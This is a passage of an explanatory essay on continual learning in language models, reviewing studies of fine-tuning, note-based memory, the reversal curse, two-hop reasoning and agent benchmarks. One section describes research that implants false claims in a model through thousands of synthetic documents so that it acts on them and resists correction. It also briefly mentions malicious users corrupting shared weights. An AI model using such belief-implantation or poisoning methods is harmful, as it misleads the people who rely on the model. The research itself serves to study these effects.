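Most of these studies compare a new method with one or two others on tasks that the new method's designers chose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, tests eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged: ACE, the system of itemised notes, and GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. The others include supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning, In-place TTT (a form of test-time training) and Cartridges, which compresses text into a trained key-value cache.

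**New domains.** The model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 points, but the model lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. Each task had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the forgetting may again be a failure to apply knowledge the model still had.

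**Changed facts.** When the card fee rises to 3 per cent, the bookkeeper's agent has to replace one fact without changing the others. The Berkeley researchers tested this with facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. In the first version, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect.

That result mostly reflected flaws in the test. Many of the "changes" were only differences in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When the researchers filtered the facts and allowed partial credit, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. But most methods, including self-distillation, then did no better on the changed facts than no training. The two reinforcement-learning methods scored slightly higher, at about 0.22 in the last month against 0.17 without training, which is a small difference with 50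 test facts per month.

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly because the rewards were noisy. Self-distillation did best, with about 62 per cent accuracy on later years. Since the reports end in 2020, the last score can cover only one later year, with 50 test reports. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so it could be little better than chance.

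**Agent experience.** The last test used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40 per cent on three steps, and to 6.7 per cent on ten. These results can't show whether notes or weight training works better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts instead of its own.

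The researchers conclude that notes and prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings, but they tested only small models with brief training. Larger models may make better use of their notes, and ACE gave large gains on AppWorld with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. The comparison better supports the researchers' other conclusion, that no single method suits every kind of change. Holding a model close to its earlier answers helps it keep skills, but makes it harder to replace an answer that has become wrong.

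### What laboratories do with deployed models

No published account suggests that a frontier laboratory continuously updates the weights of a deployed model. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote in October 2025 that language models are typically static after deployment, and Shenfeld and colleagues wrote the same in January 2026. The memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly store and reorganise text. This evidence doesn't rule out private experiments, and companies train their models further between releases, sometimes on user data.

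Continuous updates would also be harder to operate than notes. Malicious users could corrupt shared weights, and one person's private information could reach everyone else. A separate full copy of the model for each user would avoid both problems but take a great deal of storage. Personal adapters would take far less space, but the company would still have to check that each update had not damaged the model's other abilities or its safety training.

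## Can a model reason from what it has newly learned?

Methods such as self-distillation can put new facts into a model's weights, but a model that can repeat a fact may still be unable to reason from it. To build on its earlier conclusions, a system must be able to use them as premises, including in problems nobody anticipated when it learned them.

### Four tests of a new fact

Suppose the bookkeeper's company fine-tunes a model on two sentences in separate documents: "The Leeds shop takes card payments through Tessel" and "Tessel keeps 3 per cent of each sale". She can then test the model in four ways:

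1. Repeat a fact: which firm handles card payments for the Leeds shop? (Tessel.)
2. Reverse it: which shop uses Tessel? (Leeds.)
3. Combine it with another: what share of its card sales does the Leeds shop pay in fees? (3 per cent.)
4. Act on it unprompted: forecast how much the Leeds shop's £20,000 of card sales will bring into the bank. (£19,400.)

The forecast is the hardest test because the request mentions neither Tessel nor a fee, so the model has to recall both facts without a cue. A capable model can usually pass all the tests when the two sentences are in its context window, but if they are only in its weights, it may pass the first and fail the others.

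### Reversing a fact

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities. One group of facts always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and another always put the description first. Each group had 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 ways. A third group gave facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

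| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These scores are from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. For facts that put the name first, models given the description assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and a bigger dataset didn't help. Berglund and colleagues suggest that learning to predict "B" after "A" adds information about B to the network's representation of A, while nothing in the training requires it to add information about A to its representation of B.

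GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It identified celebrities' parents 79 per cent of the time, but given one of those parents, it named the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. Training to avoid discussing private individuals may have affected the results, although Llama models without that training also did much better in one direction. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but the researchers knew of no human case as extreme as the experiment with invented celebrities.

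Later work showed that the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks but doubled the amount of text to process.

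### Combining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could join facts from separate documents. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

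All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They did well on questions that required combining those facts when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

To answer immediately, a network has to find Hay in one layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the order of storage were the only obstacle, accuracy would be around 50 per cent, because about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. The researchers also trained the first kind of fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but the model still couldn't combine them.

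Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two new facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was new. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. On questions of this kind, it recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the older ones, but combined them correctly only about 20 per cent of the time.

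Balesni and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning stores "Hay" in a form suited to saying the name, not to looking up facts about Hay. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a model that has learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan should be able to name her country's head of state. Fine-tuned models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts, but on questions like this they often answered for the old country or just said "Japan".

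Shi examined the network's internal vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of". In the middle layers, where the network retrieves facts about the country, the vector still mostly resembled the old one. When Shi replaced it with the vector the original model produces on reading "This is about Japan", and changed nothing else, accuracy on one form of the test roughly doubled.

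Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, aims for the same effect by adding two terms to the usual training error:

L = L_usual + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector for the phrase, e is the vector for reading "Japan", and w sets the strength of the added terms. L_keep penalises changes to the corresponding vectors for other people. The table gives accuracy on 213 combined questions that models had to answer without written reasoning.

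| Source of the fact | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 54% | 51% | 52% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning exercises (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

In this single-author preprint, the linking entity, such as Japan, was always something the model already knew, so there was a good vector to copy. A concept that the system had only just formed might not have one, so the result may not extend to building up ideas.

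Two more studies trace the problem to how networks represent the linking entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that lower layers represent it correctly, but upper layers have learned to turn it into an answer instead of reasoning from it. Training that reuses the same circuitry helped considerably. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) restored the ability in small synthetic tests by adding examples that map each linking entity to itself.

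It is uncertain how far the failure persists in the largest models. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that it shrinks with scale on questions about real people and places, but the models might have memorised some of those answers. In practice, a model avoids the problem if it can write out "Leeds uses Tessel; Tessel keeps 3 per cent". Writing out its reasoning helps less with reversal. The model could list every shop and check which firm each uses, but this works only if it can produce a short list of candidates. In the forecast, the model would first have to recognise that card fees mattered.

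### Learning from context and learning by fine-tuning

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a dataset with putting all or a large part of that dataset in its context window. Most of the tests used nonsense words to rule out help from earlier knowledge. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp.

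On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the model could reverse facts almost perfectly when they were in its context, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on them. On 69 logical puzzles like the one about troff, the model drew some correct inferences after fine-tuning, but many more when it had the information in context.

The difference was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. The researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with invented names. Fine-tuning alone then allowed some reversals, perhaps because the model could infer them from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might also learn that eagles have wings, which would help it connect eagles with birds. Neither method did well on categories when the training articles gave only the larger group they belonged to.

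On some tests, a smaller Gemini model reasoned worse from context than after fine-tuning. Long contexts also caused enough interference that the researchers used only an eighth of the largest datasets. In a preliminary test of an invented mathematical procedure, context worked better with few examples, but fine-tuning improved steadily with more. All these results come from one model family, and the factual tests were multiple choice.

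Irrelevant material can also disrupt reasoning from context. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to guess at random when a prompt included distracting premises along with the two they needed. A small network trained on the task also guessed for a long time, then abruptly learned to ignore the distractions and became fully accurate.

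### Fast and slow learning in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain combines two complementary learning systems, the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus stores an episode quickly, often after a single experience, and keeps similar episodes separate. The neocortex changes a little with each experience and gradually learns what many of them have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent episodes, and the neocortex learns from them alongside other experience.

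One of their simulations shows why slow learning helps. A network that had learned about various birds and fish was then taught about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. Training on penguins alone damaged what it had learned about other animals. When the researchers mixed penguins with the earlier examples, the network took longer to learn about penguins but kept what it had learned about the other animals.

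Language-model systems have partial counterparts:

| In the theory | In language-model systems | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fast storage of episodes | Context window, notes and records of sessions | A harness has to retrieve the right record |
| Slow learning | Training of the weights | It normally stops when the company releases the model |
| Replay | Old examples mixed into new training | Developers choose the examples and run the training |

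Most deployed systems lack a regular path from the fast store to the slow one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories. The "dreaming" features only partly fill this gap, because they reorganise stored text without changing the weights.

Replay in machine learning has usually meant training again on exact copies of past examples, but Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that repeating "A is B" is not enough to teach a model that B is A.

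### Writing out the implications before training

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write additional training material. In one prompt, they asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In another, they gave it the whole dataset along with one chosen document, and asked for every consequence it could draw by linking the document to the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original material and the new text. For the bookkeeper's model, the new text might include "Tessel handles payments for the Leeds shop" and "The Leeds shop pays 3 per cent on card sales".

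On the celebrity reversals, this raised accuracy from near zero to about the level the model reached from context. It also gave large gains on the nonsense puzzles and often did better than context on the animal categories, although categories with only one known fact remained difficult. Splitting the generated text into separate sentences helped further, possibly because a model learns less from a sentence it can predict from the previous one.

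Such training adds no outside information about the subject. The researchers relate it to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking", in which computation makes information easier to use. In 2024, Zitong Yang and colleagues used a similar method, which they called synthetic continued pretraining. A language model picks out the people, places and ideas in a set of documents and writes new passages about how they relate. Developers then train on those passages. Lampinen and colleagues report that this improved performance on later tasks.

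A model trained this way may have memorised a conclusion instead of learning to derive it. CaKE, the method in Shi's comparison that adds reasoning exercises, improved results only on questions whose answers were already in its training text. Fine-tuning on multi-step questions that the model wrote itself produced scores of only 34 to 38 per cent on the combined questions. Lampinen and colleagues' tests can't fully separate the two possibilities, because asking for all the consequences of a dataset is likely to produce some of the test answers.

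Memorised conclusions are still useful, but no system can write all of them down. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, most of which imply nothing interesting. A process running between tasks would have to guess which combinations will matter later. The agent could use its recent failures as a guide, for example by working out the effect of card fees after a forecast went wrong. Published results for dreaming features are measured in completed tasks or remembered facts, so they don't show how much such processing improves reasoning from new knowledge.

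### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Training on a large and varied set of documents can make a model act on a new fact without prompting. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The researchers compared three methods:

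- They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
- They used AlphaEdit, a technique that directly changes selected weights, to insert the claim and its details as single sentences.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

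One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use this claim, the researchers asked it to write a program to control a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Both the prompts and the documents usually led models to act on the claims in tasks like these, except when the claims were the most obvious falsehoods. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The researchers also compared the varied documents with paraphrases and found that variety was a major reason the documents worked.

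The conditions here were very different from those in which models failed to combine two facts, so the results may not conflict. The models could write out their reasoning, and the training documents explained many implications of each claim, so some of the apparent inference could have come directly from training. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones.

Prompting and training on documents differed more when the models' claims were challenged. When the researchers told the models to distrust their recent training and reason from first principles, those trained on documents mostly kept their claims, while prompted models often abandoned them. The same happened in debates with another model. The prompted model's weights still held the true fact, so the model could return to it once the conversation cast doubt on the prompt. An agent that relies on notes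 could likewise abandon a correct conclusion if that conclusion contradicts what the model learned in training.

Firmly held conclusions are dangerous if they are wrong. With a false fact in its weights, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B did not reliably correct itself even when given up to about 1,200 tokens to reason. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but still answered 450°F. A system that trained on its own conclusions without outside checks could turn a mistaken note into a belief that its later reasoning would support.

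Claims that conflicted with basic science were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. These experiments can't show how a model would handle a discovery that overturned accepted science, because such a discovery would come with real evidence.

### Forgetting and flexible reuse

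Andrew Lampinen, the first author of the Google DeepMind comparison, argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field focused on the wrong problems. Much of the research tried to stop small networks from forgetting as they learned many tasks. He thinks cumulative learning is now the bigger weakness.

He gives several reasons to think forgetting is less fundamental than it seemed. A network often retains information about an earlier task after its performance on that task drops, and retraining only the output layers can recover much of the ability. New learning interferes less with earlier learning in wider networks, and pretraining reduces the interference further. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before.

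The last argument shows that forgetting is manageable when engineers choose the data and test the finished model. An agent that learns from whatever it encounters in its work has fewer safeguards, and Shi's results show that forgetting can be severe. After 40 passes over one new fact and its paraphrases, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept only 42 per cent of its correct answers to similar questions about other subjects. With LEGIBLE, the method that made new facts most useful, it kept 66 per cent and so still lost about a third of them.

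The other half of Lampinen's case fits the evidence well. Preventing forgetting would not have helped Berglund and colleagues' models, which had not forgotten their new facts, or Shi's, which could repeat nearly all of theirs. Both sets of models still failed to use those facts in simple ways.

Lampinen sees two possible remedies. The first is to combine existing methods, so that a system writes notes and inferences, retrieves them when needed, and later trains the model on them. He suggests that the main obstacle may be cost, particularly for updates that differ between users, and that this should fall as smaller models become more capable. But no model can fit unlimited notes in its context or train on every possible inference. The second remedy is to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights. In the brain, changes in the connections between neurons can last from milliseconds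 to a lifetime, and memory of episodes operates both within a minute and over much longer periods. Lampinen leaves open which remedy will be necessary. LEGIBLE offers some support for the first, less radical one, since it made new facts far more usable by changing only the training objective.

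## Do AI agents improve over a series of connected tasks?

An agent that keeps its conclusions and can reason from them should do better on the tenth task in a series than it would have done without the first nine. This improvement is hard to measure. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent makes many mistakes when it closes the company's accounts for January and few when it closes them for March. It may have learned from January, or March may have been an easier month. If it makes few mistakes every month, the model may have been good at bookkeeping from the start.

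### Separating learning from ability

A fair test is to give the March accounts to two copies of the same agent, one with its notes from January and February and one without. Apart from luck, any difference between their results then comes from the notes.

The tasks also have to offer something to learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) requires that agents start well below the maximum score, so the useful knowledge can't be something the model picked up in training. The tasks must share a hidden pattern, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent, and the early tasks must reveal something about it. Joining up questions from an ordinary benchmark doesn't meet these conditions, because benchmark designers usually choose independent questions.

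Asawa and colleagues call an agent stateful if it keeps its history and stateless if it starts each problem afresh. They run each system both ways on the same problems and calculate:

gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and correct answers score higher if they take fewer queries. Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without its history and 0.551 with it, out of a maximum of 1. This gain of 0.346 was 44 per cent of the possible improvement of 0.795.

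Other recent benchmarks use similar controls. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, includes agents that lose their history after each episode of a game. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares agents that practise on two related basic tasks before each advanced one with agents that attempt the advanced task directly.

### The Continual Learning Exam

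*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on longer professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, called levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design:

1. The agent compares the old version with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips.
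2. A colleague asks whether a counter in the chip can be trusted. The agent measures its errors in a simulation and explains them using the list of fixes.
3. The team decides to keep the old version and add the fixes as patches. One fix needs a signal that the old version lacks, which the agent should have found at level 1. It has to adapt that fix and rerun every case from level 2.
4. A security architect must approve the patched design. The agent rechecks its list for a new build, shows which security fixes matter, and keeps its patches working.
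5. Customers need a notice about bugs in two chips already on sale. The agent reruns its tests from levels 2 and 4 on an even older version and finds out when each bug first appeared.

If each level counts as one result, the dependency depth is 5. Not all ladders are this tightly connected, but in 88 of the 120, the instructions or marking criteria for a later level refer to a file from an earlier one.

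The models' weights stay fixed. Each harness keeps its notes and skills through all 120 ladders, while working files and records in the simulated applications last only until each ladder ends. Zhao and colleagues ran the whole exam twice. In the first run, agents could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which category of criteria it had missed and could submit once more. When an agent failed its last allowed submission, the ladder ended and the remaining levels counted as failed.

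The researchers tested 17 configurations, each a combination of a harness and a model. These are seven of them:

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Ladders finished, two submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
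| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

A second submission raised the scores of 16 of the 17 configurations, and the median change across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the extra attempt itself rather than from feedback. Claude Opus 5 passed the first level of 95 ladders when allowed one submission and 103 when allowed two. If its first submissions succeeded equally often in both runs, feedback and the retry together turned only about 8 of 25 failures into passes.

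The harness made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in the second run with Hermes-Agent, compared with 16.8 per cent with OpenClaw. This gap could come from how the two harnesses store experience, or just from how well they run the model's actions.

Marking errors may also affect the scores. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and each level has 27 on average. The AI evaluator that marks submissions agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of 732 individual judgements across 60 submissions, and disagreed on about 23. Any of these disagreements could have changed the result for a submission that met all the other criteria.

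### Does the exam show learning?

An agent that learned nothing could have produced almost the same totals as the best system. If it had the same chance q of passing every level, it would finish a ladder with probability q⁵. Setting q⁵ to 23.3 per cent gives q = 74.7 per cent. Its expected share of levels passed would then be

(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) / 5 = 45.4 per cent,

which is close to the 47.7 per cent that Claude Opus 5 achieved. The totals alone therefore can't show whether the agent learned. The results for each level give more detail:

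| Claude Opus 5, two submissions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders passed at a constant 74.7% | 90 | 67 | 50 | 37 | 28 |
| Ladders actually passed | 103 | 68 | 47 | 40 | 28 |
| Pass rate on ladders that reached this level | 86% | 66% | 69% | 85% | 70% |

This agent's pass rate does not rise steadily. Across all 17 configurations, however, the median pass rate rose from 55 per cent at level 2 to 80 per cent at level 5, counting at each level only the ladders that reached it.

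Learning could cause this rise, but so could differences in difficulty between ladders. Suppose an agent never learns and has a 90 per cent chance of passing each level in half the ladders and a 50 per cent chance in the other half. It passes 70 per cent of first levels. Most of the ladders that continue are easy ones, so it passes 76 per cent of the second levels it reaches and 87 per cent of the fifth levels. Zhao and colleagues point out this effect. The later rates also rest on few cases, since the median configuration reached level 5 on only 14 ladders.

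The average number of criteria also rises, from 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5, which could hide learning. If an agent had a constant chance of meeting each criterion, and the criteria were independent, its pass rate would fall from 86 per cent at level 1 to about 74 per cent at level 5. An agent with a steady pass rate might therefore be getting better at the work.

The most direct check is to reset stored knowledge before each ladder, a control that Zhao and colleagues suggest but don't report results for. It would measure only what agents carry from one ladder to another, such as a better way to use a spreadsheet tool. Within a ladder, an agent with no notes can still open the files it made earlier, so passing level 3 doesn't show that its memory worked.

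The exam can also test learning within a ladder, because an agent can start at any level with the necessary earlier files supplied. If an agent that started at level 4 did worse there than one that had worked through levels 1 to 3 of the same ladder, that would suggest that experience helps beyond what the files provide. The main experiments used only complete ladders.

### Continual Learning Bench

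Asawa and colleagues do report scores with and without history. Besides the database questions, their benchmark has five series of problems, which domain experts reviewed:

- **Radio monitoring:** 90 scans of a band of frequencies, in which the agent has to map all the transmitters, including ones that are silent at the moment.
- **Sales forecasting:** 12 yearly forecasts for three furniture shops, each based on one year of data from one shop.
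- **Code repair:** 19 bugs from two software projects, with a higher score for a faster fix.
- **Poker:** 120 hands against three types of opponent, each with fixed habits.
- **Patient survival:** 20 datasets from five studies of a fictional disease, each with different variables and a biased sample of patients.

The tests covered 12 combinations of a model and a memory method. The table gives the average gain across the six series for eight of them, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

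| Memory method | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
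| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history produced a much larger gain than the notepad or ACE, the system of itemised notes that did well on AppWorld. But Mem0 matched it, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad did slightly better. The task series are also short enough to favour keeping everything, whereas an agent that works for years will produce more history than its context window can hold.

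The best gain, 25.4 per cent, sounds low partly because no agent could reach 100 per cent. To get the maximum score on the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly without running any queries. But some questions, such as how many verified purchases a database contains, require at least one query however much the agent has learned. The maximum score for code repair would require the agent to fix each bug in its first step, before it has looked at the code.

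Learning curves for people working through the same series would show how much a good learner can gain. Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor the Exam gives these, so their results can't show how far agents are behind a new employee. The gain formula comes from research on human learning. Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare physics courses taken by about 6,000 students, but his figures aren't suitable for comparison here because the students took a different kind of test.

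The gains are also less certain than the intervals suggest. The researchers ran the stateful version of most systems five times but the stateless version only once, and the intervals don't account for variation in the stateless score. On code repair, GPT-5.4's stateless totals ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 depending on the harness or memory method, even though none of these agents had any history. That range is wider than most of GPT-5.4's gains on this task.

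### Failures to revise and reuse conclusions

Halfway through the database task, a migration changes some tables and prices, so a few of the agent's earlier findings are no longer true. Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems often kept their early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Agents also made the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast that sales would grow about 16 per cent a year, from 321 to 580. It should have used its earlier view of long-term demand in New York to moderate both forecasts.

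In the patient-survival task, an agent had useful conclusions but didn't apply them. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on variables that were missing from the current dataset but that it had seen in earlier studies. The agent decided that these 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same survival figures, which earned almost no credit.

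To find out whether systems mainly adapt to new conditions or retain older knowledge, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent has only older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on later problems under the same conditions. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, and the full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. Some of this imbalance arises because the calculation weights each part by its number of problems. In poker, for example, only 5 of the 120 hands count towards stability, and the agent has no history on the first of them.

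### Controlling how tasks are related

A system may show little gain because it learns badly or because its earlier tasks were no use for the later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by controlling how the tasks are related. In their compositional series, a later task can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier one. In their naive series, nothing guarantees that earlier work will help. The bookkeeper could build a compositional series by asking for a list of card fees, then a reconciliation that needs the fees, and then a cash forecast that needs the reconciliation.

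The tests cover coding, online research and language reasoning, with agents that store experience outside their weights. The naive series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional series showed more clearly which designs had greater plasticity, the ability to learn from new experience. On naive series and on tasks held back from the series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse.

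A test of this kind has to cover three abilities: learning from new tasks, keeping earlier abilities (stability), and applying experience to tasks outside the series (generalisation). *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the Berkeley comparison of eight methods, gives formulas for two related quantities. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the agent has learned from the first i tasks, and let K be the number of tasks:

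backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k = 2 to K

Suppose an agent learns to match deposits and then to prepare tax returns. Its score on tax returns is 40 per cent at the start and 46 per cent after it has learned only to match deposits, so forward transfer is 6 points. Its score on deposits is 80 per cent when it finishes that task and 70 per cent after it learns to prepare tax returns, so backward transfer is −10 points. Forward transfer is better evidence that the agent builds on its earlier work.

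### Which experience carries over

Agents benefit most reliably from remembering facts about an environment that changes little. In the database, radio and sales tasks, all 12 systems in *Continual Learning Bench* scored higher with their history than without it, though ACE's gain on the radio task was negligible. GPT-5.4's total on the radio task rose from 19.8 to 46.2 out of 90 when it had its full history. Much of this improvement comes from retention, because an agent scores higher just by continuing to list transmitters that have gone silent. In the sales task, agents could also save data from earlier years and fit a model to all of it, which requires doing more with what they kept.

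In the poker, code-repair and patient-survival tasks, keeping the history lowered the score in 16 of 36 cases. A memory method that helped in one task could do harm in another. With its notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its sales total from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12, but its poker winnings fell from 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) to 115. Its poker opponents changed several times during the series, so notes about one may have misled it against the next.

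Procedures carry over best between tasks of the same kind. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that wrote down causal lessons after each attempt at a simulated task. The agent improved most when it repeated a task, and less on new tasks or in new surroundings. *AdMem* (2026) reports that long-term memory helped when similar situations came up again, and that the benefit depended on how much useful knowledge the tasks shared.

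A skill that helps with one kind of task can damage performance on others if the agent retrieves it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows this over 12 rounds of code repair in which several families of tasks recur. The experiment varied only which tasks could retrieve each skill, and kept the proposed skills and the decisions to accept them the same. That alone determined whether a skill that was useful for its own family raised or lowered overall performance. Restricting each skill to its own family prevents some of the harm, but also stops the agent from finding uses for it elsewhere.

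Another safeguard is to test each change on old tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) evaluates RELAI-VCL, a method that rejects an edit to the agent's harness if it breaks something the agent could already do, even if it improves results on new tasks. This protects earlier abilities when a program can check the answers, but offers less protection for judgements like the sales forecasts, whose errors may not show up for years.

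Agents did worst when they had to combine evidence from several earlier tasks to reach a conclusion. In the patient-survival task, each study is biased, and only comparing studies shows which patient traits affect survival. Seven of the 12 systems did worse with their history than without it. No system found the underlying pattern, although the experts who reviewed the task judged that it could be learned from the data. Spurious correlations appear to have misled the agents, and the lack of scores between studies may also explain part of the failure.

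## Have AI systems built new results on their own earlier results?

In the benchmarks, agents did worst when a conclusion needed evidence from several earlier tasks. Other AI systems have worked on narrower problems or with far more computation, and some of them clearly build on their own earlier results.

Dependency depth measures how far a system has built on its own results. By this measure, a chain of ten theorems, each depending on the one before, counts for more than seven hundred theorems that each depend only on human mathematics. Long proofs complicate the count because one proof may contain dozens of lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one) that depend on one another. Such a proof is evidence of long reasoning within a task, but to build on an earlier result, a system has to finish that result in one task and use it in a later one.

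### Learning from its own games

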